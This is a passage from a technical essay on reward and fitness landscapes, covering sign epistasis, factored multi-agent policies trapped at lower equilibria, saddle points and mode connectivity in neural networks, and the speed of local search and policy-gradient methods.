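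In log-linear learning, the noise never fades. One player at a time redraws its choice, picking each option with a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reward the option would bring. A larger β makes harmful choices rarer. Garrido-Merchán computes the long-run result for a stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 4 each for hunting a stag together, a lone stag hunter earns 1, and a hare hunter always earns 3. At β = 10, the hunters spend 99.995% of their time both hunting hare, which earns them 3 each instead of 4.

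Garrido-Merchán concludes that noisy independent learners select the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistakes, even if another gives higher rewards. In the stag hunt, that conclusion depends on each hunter having a separate reward. A hunter gains by changing plan exactly when the change raises a function that equals −1 for two stag hunters, 0 for two hare hunters and −2 for one of each. Adding 2 to each value gives the rewards of the two-unit program, with stag as miles and hare as kilometres. When all choices share one reward, this function is the reward, so the same noise favours the higher peak. A program stuck in miles would eventually escape, but at β = 10 it would need about 44,000 revisions on average.

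Whether an equilibrium traps training also depends on whether it is strict. Peshkin and colleagues tested a game in which the first of two agents picks either a safe branch worth 5 or a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they differ. Always taking the safe branch is an equilibrium as long as the second agent acts fairly randomly, but it is not strict, because the second agent's action then has no effect. In training, the agents typically drifted towards the safe branch at first. But under the softmax, the first agent never entirely stopped trying the risky branch, and those rare attempts gradually taught the second agent to commit to one action. All ten runs ended with a reward close to 10.

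The way a policy is parameterized can also create traps that the reward table lacks. Peshkin and colleagues show that if a single parameter controls an agent's behaviour, the expected reward J can have two peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at the lower one even though the agent could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. This cannot happen when every choice has its own probability, because J is then linear in each probability.

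### Wright's mean fitness is the same polynomial

If versions of different genes combine at random, Wright's surface of mean fitness, W, has the same formula as J, with fitness in place of reward. Let pᵢ be the frequency of one of the two versions of gene i. The share of each genotype is then the product of the frequencies of its gene versions.

Wright's rule for how selection climbs this surface follows from a simpler one, which *Making the most of potential* derives as a special case of a learning algorithm: a version's next share is its present share times its fitness, divided by the mean fitness. Write w₁ for the average fitness of organisms that carry the version and w₀ for that of the others. Then W = p w₁ + (1 − p) w₀, and the frequency changes by

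Δp = p w₁/W − p = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)/W

The difference w₁ − w₀ is the slope of W with respect to p, so this is Wright's rule with a different divisor. Wright divides by 2W because his rule describes organisms with two copies of each gene.

Suppose fitness takes the values from the two-unit program, which are 1 with neither change, 0 with only one and 2 with both. If each change starts at a frequency of 30%, one generation of selection lowers both frequencies to 27%, and the population eventually loses both changes, even though organisms with both leave twice as many offspring as those with neither. If each change starts at 35%, both frequencies rise to 37% after one generation and keep rising.

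Chastain and colleagues proved in 2014 that sexual reproduction under weak selection changes gene frequencies as if the genes were players in a coordination game, as Meir and Parkes (2015) recount in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*. Each gene version is an action, and fitness is the shared payoff. Each gene follows the multiplicative weights update algorithm, which multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that increases with its payoff. The theorem assumes that gene versions keep combining at random. Meir and Parkes confirm that the gene frequencies match the algorithm's and extend the result to a more general setting.

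A factored policy therefore resembles a population that reshuffles its genes completely every generation, which usually keeps rare pairs of useful mutations from spreading.

### The climbing game

Researchers who train teams of agents have studied this kind of trap for decades, often with the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two learners each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the reward in the table.

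| | Second learner: A | Second learner: B | Second learner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learner: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First learner: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First learner: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

There are two strict peaks, AA with a reward of 11 and BB with 7. They are opposite corners of a reciprocal square, and the valley between them is deep. If one learner switches from B to A alone, the reward falls from 7 to −30. CC, with 5, is not a peak, because the first learner can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B.

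Learners that start with equal probabilities first move towards CC. When the partner chooses equally among the three options, A gives each learner an average reward of −6.3, and B gives about as little. C gives the first learner 1.7 and the second 3.7. If the partner splits its remaining choices equally between B and C, A becomes better than C for the first learner only when the partner chooses A more than 61% of the time, and for the second only above 65%.

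*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) uses the standard name for this problem, relative overgeneralisation. It occurs when a worse equilibrium offers a higher average payoff against arbitrary choices by the partner, which draws learners to wide, low peaks instead of narrow, high ones. In the paper's account, if both learners still occasionally try other options after reaching CC, the first moves to B, the second follows, and they stop at BB with a reward of 7.

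Claus and Boutilier's companion example, the penalty game, isolates the effect of averaging. The learners earn 10 if both choose A or both choose C, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if only one of them chooses B. If one chooses A and the other C, they receive a penalty k. Against a partner that chooses at random, A and C each earn (10 + k)/3 on average and B earns 2/3, so B is the best choice whenever k is below −8. The shortest path from BB to AA passes through a reward of 0 but avoids the penalty. The penalty can still lead a factored policy to BB, because the slopes average over every combination the policy produces.

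Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the climbing game to test a popular remedy, the centralised critic. Many methods train each policy using a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward an action will bring. A decentralised critic bases its estimate on one learner's action, while a centralised critic uses both learners' actions and can therefore represent the whole table. Researchers had widely assumed that this would help learners coordinate.

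In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the learners settled on CC. A central controller that chose both actions together always found AA. Lyu and colleagues also proved that the two kinds of critic give the same gradient on average. A centralised critic can correctly estimate the value of AA as 11, but the update to the first learner's policy still averages that value with the −30 and 0 that A yields when the partner chooses B or C. The learners therefore miss AA because they choose independently, and better knowledge of the rewards does not change this.

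These runs are good evidence that factored learners miss the best combination, but weaker evidence that they were stuck at a peak. The table shows an uphill step from CC, although Lyu and colleagues call the outcome a local optimum. The learners had probably almost stopped trying B, which made further progress very slow. With enough exploration they should have reached BB, which is a real trap.

Similar failures occur in larger tasks. Lyu and colleagues tested one in which two agents must push a heavy box together, either to a near target for a reward of 10 or to a far one for 100. Agents trained with either kind of critic chose the near target. Agents trained with a third kind, which estimates value from the state of the world instead of the agents' observations, reached the far one. Such a critic can give a systematically wrong gradient, but here the error apparently helped. Some cooperative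 tasks, such as the navigation tasks in the same study, have no trap because they contain no worse equilibrium where the agents could get stuck.

Palmer and colleagues built a grid world in which two firefighter agents each make one irrevocable decision, with rewards ordered as in the climbing game. They varied whether the agents could see each other's choice. Two existing methods that partly ignore bad outcomes mostly found better combinations when the agents could watch each other decide, and settled on worse ones when they couldn't. These methods learn the values of actions instead of following a policy gradient, but the result fits the same explanation, since an agent that can see its partner's choice no longer has to choose independently.

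Researchers still use the climbing game as a test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included it among the benchmarks in *QSIM* to measure how well algorithms escape from lower peaks.

### Where policies choose independently

Teams of agents are the clearest real case. Lyu and colleagues describe how developers often train such agents together, with access to all the information, but let each one act on its own observations. In the StarCraft benchmark many researchers in this field use, for example, each agent controls one combat unit and sees only what is near that unit.

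A single controller that produces several outputs at once can have the same structure. Many robot controllers sample each joint's command independently, given the sensor readings. The joints then correspond to the separate learners, and training can get caught in a reciprocal trap when a new movement requires two joints to change together.

Independence in these cases means independence given what each part of the policy observes. If the task description specifies kilometres, the writer and the reader can both follow it without guessing what the other will do. Without a shared signal, a factored policy cannot express some mixtures. Peshkin and colleagues give the example of a diet that should consist of vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal 90% of the time. A factored policy with the same proportions of each item produces a mismatched meal 18% of the time. For the same reason,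 the two-unit policy cannot move gradually from miles to kilometres without producing mismatches.

Language models fit the description only in some uses. Two copies of a model that write the two parts of the program without seeing each other's work choose independently given their instructions. A single model that writes both parts in one answer does not choose independently, because it produces the reader part after the writer part and can make the units match.

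## The case that large networks rarely meet such traps

Many machine learning researchers doubt that large networks often meet such traps. They argue that with millions of parameters, a point from which every direction leads down should be very rare. A large network also has room to build a new solution beside the old one. And a single model can make one choice depend on another, which removes the cause of the trap in the two-unit program. Most of the research behind this view is about losses, so its "local minima" correspond to peaks in a reward landscape and its "barriers" to valleys.

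### Why most stationary points should be saddles

At a stationary point the gradient is zero, and whether the point is a peak depends on the curvature there. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, give the curvature along perpendicular directions, one for each parameter. At a peak the landscape curves down along all of these directions, and at a saddle it curves down along only some.

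If each direction at a stationary point curved up or down with equal probability, independently of the others, the point would be a peak with probability 2^(−N) in a landscape with N parameters. That is one in 1,024 for ten parameters and less than one in 10^30 for a hundred.

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) took a more careful version of this argument from physics. Bray and Dean had studied smooth random landscapes whose heights follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Their model has a weaker form of independence, in which the entries of the Hessian behave like independent random numbers apart from a shift common to all directions. The shift depends on the height of the point, so many directions curve up low on the landscape and almost all curve down near the top. Peaks far below the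 highest one are therefore exponentially rare, and nearly all peaks are close to the top. This claim about height matters more than the number of saddles, because training that converges has to stop somewhere, and stopping near the top loses little reward.

Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. They located stationary points with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as readily as to peaks. As predicted, stationary points with worse loss had a larger share of directions that led to improvement. The eigenvalues did not follow the predicted distribution exactly, and many were close to zero. Plateaus therefore tend to surround saddles, and a network crossing one can look trapped even though it can still improve.

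### How independent the directions are

The coin-tossing argument gives the wrong probability for the biologists' fully random landscape. A variant with L neighbours is a peak there with probability 1/(L + 1), not 2^(−L). With 100 neighbours, that is about 1% rather than one in 10^30. The comparisons are not independent because they all involve the variant's own fitness, so a very fit variant is likely to be fitter than every neighbour. Having many directions therefore protects much less against traps when a single step changes the score almost at random than when the landscape is smooth.

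The argument has another gap when applied to factored policies. Their expected reward is linear in each probability, so the eigenvalues of its Hessian sum to zero. Any interior stationary point with nonzero curvature is therefore a saddle, even with only two choices. The traps are at the corners, where the slope is not zero and the signs of the curvature cannot be used to identify them.

Later theory has not settled whether bad local peaks are rare in neural networks. Choromanska and colleagues derived a similar result, that such peaks are improbable, from a simplified model of a deep network. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, object that the simplifications are arguably unrealistic.

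### Two algorithms in one network

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed that gradient descent tends towards general internal mechanisms. In a forum discussion of this proposal, a reader familiar with chip design asked how a network could change gradually from one multiplication algorithm to another, since a half-converted multiplier would presumably give worse answers than either algorithm. The reader accepted the statistical argument for independent parameters but pointed out that training makes parameters depend on one another.

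The reader's example was the wiring of a one-megabyte memory circuit. Changing any one of its millions of connections makes the circuit worse, but changing many together, for instance by adding a row of cells and removing a column, might improve it. So the existing design is a peak, even though the space of possible designs has millions of dimensions.

Another participant agreed that the answer depended on independence, but expected large networks to have enough of it to make such peaks rare. A network could compute both algorithms and output a weighted mixture:

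a × cascade(x, y) + (1 − a) × Karatsuba(x, y)

Here "cascade" multiplies with a chain of adders, and "Karatsuba" is a faster method for large numbers. Training could move a from 1 to 0 without passing through a broken multiplier if the network is large enough to hold both algorithms with no shared parameters. The same participant called this a toy example and thought it unlikely that two multiplication algorithms would develop side by side. The first reader replied that the example starts with A and B together and prunes A, rather than moving from A to B. On this view, it restates the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network already contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task alone.

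The mixture removes the valley under common losses. If both algorithms are right, so is every mixture of them. If B is better and the loss is the squared error, the loss falls from the first step, because a blend's loss is never higher than the average of the two losses with the same weights. A grader that only passes or fails answers can bring the valley back. If A reports a distance as 10 miles and B as 16 kilometres, an equal blend reports 13, which is wrong in both units. A network that picked one of the two answers at random would avoid this problem, since its expected reward would change linearly from A's to B's as the probability of picking B rose.

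The objection about pruning concerns where B comes from. Spare capacity helps here too, because an unfinished B does no harm while its output weight is zero. Suppose the network scores 1 while it uses A, whether or not B is finished, 0 if it switches to an unfinished B, and 2 if it switches to a finished one. Building B before switching keeps the score at 1, so the landscape is flat where there would have been a valley. But while B's output weight is exactly zero, its parameters have no effect on the score, so their gradient is zero and gives training no direction for building B.

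Real networks start with small random weights, so a partly formed mechanism can have some influence and receive some gradient. Something like the forum's mixture may occur in grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. On one account, a memorising mechanism and a general one coexist for a time, and a penalty on large weights gradually favours the general one because it needs smaller weights for the same output.

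The benefit of spare capacity is easier to prove for a single neuron. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a result of Fukumizu and Amari. Replacing one neuron in a trained network with two copies, and splitting its output weight a between them as γa and (1 − γ)a, leaves the network's function unchanged for every γ. A peak of the small network therefore becomes a line of stationary points in the larger one. These are usually saddles, because the two copies can change in different ways.

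Part of the line consists of peaks only if all the eigenvalues of a certain matrix have the same sign. The matrix has one row for each weight entering the neuron, so with more inputs, more signs have to agree. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks of one to five hidden neurons on a function of two inputs. When the neurons had no bias (a constant term added to their inputs), 10% to 30% of runs ended on such a stretch. With biases, almost all such stretches disappeared.

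### Policies that correlate their choices

In a factored policy, p and q determine the probabilities of all four combinations. Suppose each combination has its own probability instead: w00 for neither change, w10 and w01 for one change, and w11 for both. The expected reward of the two-unit program is then

J = 1 × w00 + 0 × w10 + 0 × w01 + 2 × w11

This is linear in the four probabilities. Moving probability from "neither" to "both" always raises J, so the only peak is the policy that always makes both changes. The reward table still contains a valley, but the policy can reach the peak without crossing it. Halfway there, the policy uses miles throughout in half its attempts and kilometres throughout in the other half, for an average reward of 1.5. A factored policy with p = q = 1/2 averages only 0.75, because half its programs mix the units.

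The difference also affects what training learns from failures. In the factored policy that starts at p = q = 0.01, the many failures that change only one part make both switches rarer. If each combination has its own probability, those failures count only against w10 and w01. Under the replicator equation, w11 grows at the rate

w11 × (2 − R)

where R, the current average reward, is about 0.98. The rate is positive from the start but proportional to w11 itself. In practice, training also has to sample the combination before it can reinforce it. If w11 is 0.0001, a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6%. That is one batch in 157. The trap has turned into a long wait.

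A language model that writes the program from start to finish lies between these two cases. Suppose it uses kilometres in the writer with probability p. After a writer in kilometres, it produces a matching reader with probability m, and after a writer in miles it always keeps the reader in miles. Then

J = (1 − p) + 2pm

The slope in m is 2p, which is never negative, so training never discourages matching. The slope in p is 2m − 1, which is negative when the model matches less than half the time. A model that seldom matches therefore first learns to avoid kilometres, which removes the attempts from which it could have learned to match.

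How much this matters depends on the starting value of m. For a softmax policy with a small p and exact gradients, p shrinks by a factor of

exp(½ × [1/(m(1 − m)) − 4])

before m reaches one half and p begins to recover. The factor is 1.5 if m starts at 30%, 35 if it starts at 10%, and about 10^21 if it starts at 1%. In the last case the policy would never recover in practice, although no strict peak holds it. The natural gradient, which does not neglect rare choices in the same way, reduces that last factor to 5. A capable language model that has written kilometres in one half of a program will usually read kilometres in the other half, so its m is high and it has little to overcome.

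*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when a large neural network computes the policy, the parameter settings that earn at least a given reward form a single connected region, whatever that reward is. A path therefore joins any two of these settings without dropping below that reward, which rules out strict peaks lower than the highest. The theorem assumes that the network is sufficiently over-parameterised and that its layers get narrower towards the output. In the factored two-unit policy, by contrast, the settings that earn more than 2/3 form two separate regions, one around each peak.

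Even so, the theorem does not guarantee that the gradient follows such a path. In the language model example, all policies with p = 0 earn a reward of exactly 1. If m is below one half, raising p slightly lowers the reward. Increasing m past one half first would leave the reward unchanged, and raising p would then increase it, but at p = 0 the gradient does not point toward higher m.

### Peaks in small networks

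Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, found early evidence that real networks meet few obstacles. They trained seven models and measured the loss along the straight line from the initial to the trained parameters. For most of them, including image classifiers and a recurrent model of text, the loss fell smoothly all the way. One convolutional network had a wide, low barrier near its starting point. A generative model had a poor local peak on the line, but training had gone around it.

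Researchers can draw this line only after training has found its endpoint, and training itself took a different, winding route. The seven models were also already known to perform well. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may succeed only on problems without serious obstacles, and that the sample would then be missing networks that meet such obstacles. Even when the route to one solution is clear, a better solution may lie beyond a valley.

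Other researchers tried to classify every stationary point of a very small network. They most often used XOR, a task in which the network should answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The correct answers form the pattern of a reciprocal square, but over the inputs rather than the parameters. Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2020), in *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error*, describe how the conclusions changed. Hamey claimed that the XOR landscape has no poor local peaks. A year later, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and a colleague found stationary points there but showed that they were saddles. Mehta and colleagues later found local peaks, and more of them in networks with larger hidden layers.

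Some of the disagreement in this field is about definitions. A flat ridge can consist entirely of local peaks, meaning that no small step from any of them leads higher, and still have an end from which the ground rises. Petzka and Sminchisescu call such a ridge non-attracting. The language model policies with p = 0 form one. Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that non-attracting ridges exist even in arbitrarily wide networks, which disproved a conjecture that these networks have no local peaks lower than the highest. They also proved that in extremely wide networks every lower peak belongs to such a ridge, so there is always a way to escape without descending. Steepest ascent can still stop on the ridge, although random noise in training should eventually carry the network off it.

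"Extremely wide" means that one hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The theorem also requires that the later layers not form a bottleneck. It does not cover language models, which have many thousands of neurons per layer but train on trillions of words.

Bosman and colleagues sampled landscapes with random walks that followed the gradient, and found fewer local peaks as the number of parameters grew. This method counts only the peaks that the walks come across, so the finding need not contradict the XOR result. As in the biologists' landscapes, the total number of peaks can rise while each climber becomes less likely to meet one.

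Martinelli and colleagues describe channels that look like flat peaks unless inspected closely, but along which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly. Inside a channel, the input weights of two neurons become equal while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The pair gradually turns into a new kind of unit, which the two neurons can only approximate with finite weights. Ordinary training reached such channels with substantial probability on every dataset in the study, and more often when the target function was rough. The networks that ended up in them had losses similar to the others, so the channels were slow but not especially bad.

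### Paths between trained networks

If training got caught on isolated peaks, separate runs should end at points separated by deep valleys. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) searched for curved paths between trained networks and recorded the worst loss on each path. They trained four kinds of small network, each with tens of thousands of parameters, to classify or reconstruct images of handwritten digits. For each kind, they compared stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from small random batches of the data, with a quasi-Newton method, which uses all the data and also accounts for curvature.

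In three of the four kinds, the paths between gradient descent solutions had lower barriers than those between quasi-Newton solutions. The quasi-Newton solutions fitted the training data better but were more isolated, and in the same three kinds, further fitting made them worse on new data. So these landscapes do contain isolated peaks, and whether training ends on one depends partly on the method.

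In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured the barrier on the straight line between two independently trained language models. A network can compute the same function with its neurons in a different order or its internal coordinates rotated, so two similar models may have very different weights. Li and Shen adjusted both models without changing their outputs, choosing the adjustments that made the barrier lowest. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of open models.

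| Parameters | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 4.60 means that, at the worst point, the typical probability of the correct next token is about a hundred times lower than in the original models. After alignment, it is only about 20% lower. Barriers stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but were notably higher for OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, so size alone does not explain the result. Size does seem to help in other experiments. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening networks, without reordering their neurons, improved the merged model until it matched the originals.

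Most of the original valley between the Pythia models thus came from arbitrary differences in how their neurons were arranged. Training never had to cross it, because the models on either side were about equally good. A trap requires a worse solution on one side and a better one on the other, so removing this valley is only indirect evidence about traps.

### Measurements on language models

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive curvature measurements, covering more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Throughout pretraining, the landscape still had directions that curved towards improvement, so the models were not at a peak. After the first phase of training, this curvature was less than a tenth as strong as the strongest curvature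 the other way. These models do not fit the coin-tossing picture, in which the two kinds of curvature are equally common and strong, although the version from physics does predict such a shift as the loss falls.

Other measurements give the same sign but different sizes. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) finds that, with directions rescaled as the optimiser does, the curvature towards improvement is as strong as the opposite kind at a batch size of 64, and much stronger at 1,024. Cai and colleagues, who apply a similar rescaling, caution that estimates from a single batch exaggerate the curvature towards improvement, and they designed their method to avoid this.

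*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) finds very strong curvature towards improvement in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, but calls the result only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model or what data it used. The measurement used a small public text dataset, so it may describe a different landscape from the one on which training ended.

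A flat stretch in a training curve is also weak evidence of a peak. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such stretches in models of 93 million and 170 million parameters. The learning rate normally rises gradually at the start of training. When they shortened this warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then levelled off. Curvature is very high early in training, so large steps overshoot. The models later moved into flatter regions, where steps of the same size no longer overshot.

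All these measurements concern pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. For reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, two studies found that training follows a very direct route. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the weight changes in each part of a model lie almost entirely along one direction. Keeping only that direction preserved nearly all the accuracy gained on mathematics problems, and progress along it was nearly linear in the number of training steps. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolated linearly from the scores that a model assigned to possible next tokens at two checkpoints. The extrapolated model averaged 46.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for the model that continued training.

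These runs evidently reached better policies by moving in a straight line, without having to go around obstacles. But a straight path can also lead to a poor peak. If the factored two-unit policy starts at p = q = 0.2, it moves in a straight line to the lower of its two peaks.

No published study appears to have measured sign epistasis between the weights of a neural network. Biologists count it by classifying every pair of mutations in every available variant, as *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) describes. The closest attempt outside biology is probably *Epistatic pathways in evolvable mechanical networks* (2024), which maps every combination of nine changes that together reverse a mechanical network's function and finds strong epistasis.

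Applying this procedure to a language model would require sampling, since a billion weights form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and the result would depend on the step size. The curvature measurements cannot replace this count, because the kind of epistasis also depends on the slopes. A count could show how often two weight changes raise the reward only when made together but, as in biology, not how often training gets trapped.

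## The case that slow progress, not trapping, is the main obstacle

Training can fail to find a better policy even when no valley stands in the way. The path up may have too many steps, or the slope may be so gentle that each step gains almost nothing. Theorists have proved that both can happen on landscapes with a single peak, and that the delay can be longer than any practical training run. But many of the worst cases for one climbing method disappear under another.

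### Long climbs to a single peak

A landscape is semismooth if fixing some of its yes-or-no choices always leaves a smaller landscape with a single peak. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, in *When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?*, bring together two older results about such landscapes. The first is that a landscape is semismooth exactly when it contains no reciprocal sign epistasis. The second is that from every starting point in a semismooth landscape, some climb reaches the peak in as many steps as there are choices to correct. With 30 choices, the shortest climb never takes more than 30 steps.

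A climber that sees only its neighbours does not know the way, and it may take a much longer route that also goes uphill at every step. The classic example is the Klee-Minty cube, which Victor Klee and George Minty published in 1972. With n choices, it has a climb of 2^n − 1 steps, which visits every combination. With three changes, A, B and C, the climb looks like this:

| Step | Changes present | Score |
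|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 |
| 1 | C | 1 |
| 2 | B, C | 2 |
| 3 | B | 3 |
| 4 | A, B | 4 |
| 5 | A, B, C | 5 |
| 6 | A, C | 6 |
| 7 | A | 7 |

Each row differs from the one above by a single change. On each of the cube's six faces, the two best corners are neighbours, so no pair of changes shows reciprocal sign epistasis. The peak, A alone, is one step from the start, but a climber that adds C first may pass through all eight combinations, switching C four times and B twice. With 30 choices, the same pattern gives a climb of about 1.07 billion steps.

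A climber may not take such a climb even when one exists. Steepest ascent, which always takes the step with the largest gain, adds A immediately. Random ascent, which is equally likely to choose any step that improves the score, needs 3.1 steps on average from the same start. To prove that a method is slow, theorists have to design a landscape that makes that particular method slow.

Researchers have found families of semismooth landscapes that make local search slow for most popular methods, including steepest ascent, random ascent and rules that make several improving changes at once. According to Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, researchers generally believe that such a family exists for every local search method. These are worst cases, though, and the same paper notes that local search seems to find good solutions quickly in practice.

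Landscapes with several peaks can be slow too. On some of them, every climb from certain starting points takes exponentially many steps to reach any local peak, even a poor one. A climber starting at one of those points would run out of time before it could get trapped. By contrast, when n choices interact only in pairs and the pattern of interactions has no loops, no climb takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 465 for 30 choices, whatever method the climber uses.

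### When random climbing is fast

In a smooth landscape, each choice has one best setting regardless of the others, so a climber never has to undo a step. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez study a weaker condition called conditional smoothness. In a conditionally smooth landscape, the choices have an order of dependence, and each choice has one best setting once the choices it depends on have reached their final settings.

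The three-change example meets the condition of conditional smoothness. Adding A always helps. Once A is present, removing B always helps, and once B is gone, removing C helps. The program with the labelled file also meets the condition, with the label first, then the reader, then the writer. That program contains a reciprocal pair, so conditional smoothness can hold even on a landscape that is not semismooth.

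Random ascent is fast on these landscapes because correcting the earliest choice in the order that is still set wrong always raises the score, and no later step will undo the correction. With n choices, at most n improving steps are available at any time, so random ascent makes this correction within n steps on average. It therefore reaches the peak in at most about n² steps, or 900 for 30 choices.

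Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez prove tighter limits than this, and similar limits for many other methods. These include simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a step down, and a method that makes every currently improving change at once. The second method needs no more steps than the longest chain of dependent choices. In the three-change example, it jumps from no changes to all three, then removes B, then C.

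None of the fast methods leaves an available improvement unused for long, but steepest ascent can. If correcting an early choice offers only a small gain, steepest ascent may keep passing it over while it adjusts later choices for larger gains. When it finally corrects the early choice, it has to adjust the later ones again.

In 1988, Haken and Luby built a network of 7n on-off units on which steepest ascent takes about 2^n steps, so 210 units lead to about a billion steps. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez show that this landscape is conditionally smooth, which means that random ascent climbs it quickly. Steepest ascent also becomes fast if one step in ten is a random improving step, because its expected time is then at most ten times the upper bound for random ascent.

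Steepest ascent in these results changes one choice at a time, so its slowness does not carry over directly to gradient ascent, which changes every parameter at once. It is also hard to check which kind of landscape a training run has. An efficient test can recognise conditional smoothness when choices interact only in pairs and a full list of the interactions is available, but a neural network's reward landscape comes with no such list. An efficient test for semismoothness probably does not exist.

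### Detours and repeated changes

Long climbs on a semismooth landscape come from simple sign epistasis. Ribeca and colleagues proved that a landscape contains uphill paths that make a change and later reverse it if and only if the landscape has simple sign epistasis.

Simple sign epistasis can lengthen a climb without trapping the climber. Suppose the score is 1 with neither change, 0 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 4 with both. A climber that starts with only the first change can add the second and go from 0 to 4 in one step. It can also drop the first change, add the second and then put the first one back, which takes three steps. The score rises at every step on both routes. When beneficial mutations are rare and spread one at a time, the time a population needs is proportional to the number of steps.

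Since simple sign epistasis is several times as common as the reciprocal kind when interactions are weak, detours should be more widespread than valleys. The effect is present but small in measured landscapes of four sites, where ten percentage points more simple sign epistasis went with uphill paths 0.12 steps longer on average, while ten points more reciprocal sign epistasis went with paths 0.18 steps shorter. Four sites leave little room for detours. The theorem also proves only that a detour exists, and a climber may well take the direct route.

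### The linear programming results of November 2026

The Klee-Minty cube comes from linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities enclose a many-sided solid, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, climbs from corner to corner along its edges. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI solved the two big open problems in this field in November 2026.

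One of them concerns how far apart two corners of a solid can be. Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough to connect any two corners of a solid with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded that limit by only 5%. Researchers then asked whether the distance is always within some polynomial in n and d. OpenAI answered that no such polynomial exists. Kalai (2026) also covers the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

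Disser, Loho and colleagues had pointed out that the conjecture would be true if some rule always kept the simplex method to a polynomial number of steps. The conjecture has been disproved, so no such rule exists. On the hardest solids, even a climber that knew the best route would need more than a polynomial number of steps.

This does not happen on semismooth landscapes. Their variants sit at the corners of an n-dimensional cube, where any two corners are at most n edges apart, and an uphill route of at most n edges always leads to the peak. The difficulty is still finding that route.

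OpenAI's other result is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the size of the problem, however many digits the numbers have. The algorithm uses the program's inequalities, while a population or a local search can use only the scores of nearby variants. Many semismooth landscapes also do not correspond to any linear program. So neither result changes what is known about how fast a population or a local search finds the peak of a semismooth landscape.

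### Policies that improve too slowly

Some reinforcement learning landscapes also have no traps. Bhandari and Russo (2019) proved in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that every stationary point is optimal if a policy's action probabilities can be set separately in every situation and training covers all the situations that matter.

Their counterexample shows that training can get stuck when a policy lacks that freedom. An agent can be on the left or on the right. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per period, staying on the right carries none, and moving carries a penalty of 2. If future penalties carry enough weight, the agent should go right and stay there. But suppose the policy picks "right" with the same probability θ in both places, and θ is small. The agent then occasionally moves right, for a penalty of 2, and almost always moves straight back, for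 another 2. Training therefore lowers θ to zero and gets stuck there. With a separate probability for each place, the agent can first learn to stay on the right when it is there, which then makes leaving the left worthwhile.

For softmax policies with this freedom, Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that exact gradient ascent reaches the optimum in the limit. Their proof gave no indication of how long this takes. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. For a single choice among several options with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

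1 / (c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in training. From a uniform start with three options, c is at least one third, and the same paper guarantees a gap below 0.01 after 4,500 updates. If c is 0.001, the formula guarantees that gap only after 100 million. These are upper limits, and actual training may be faster.

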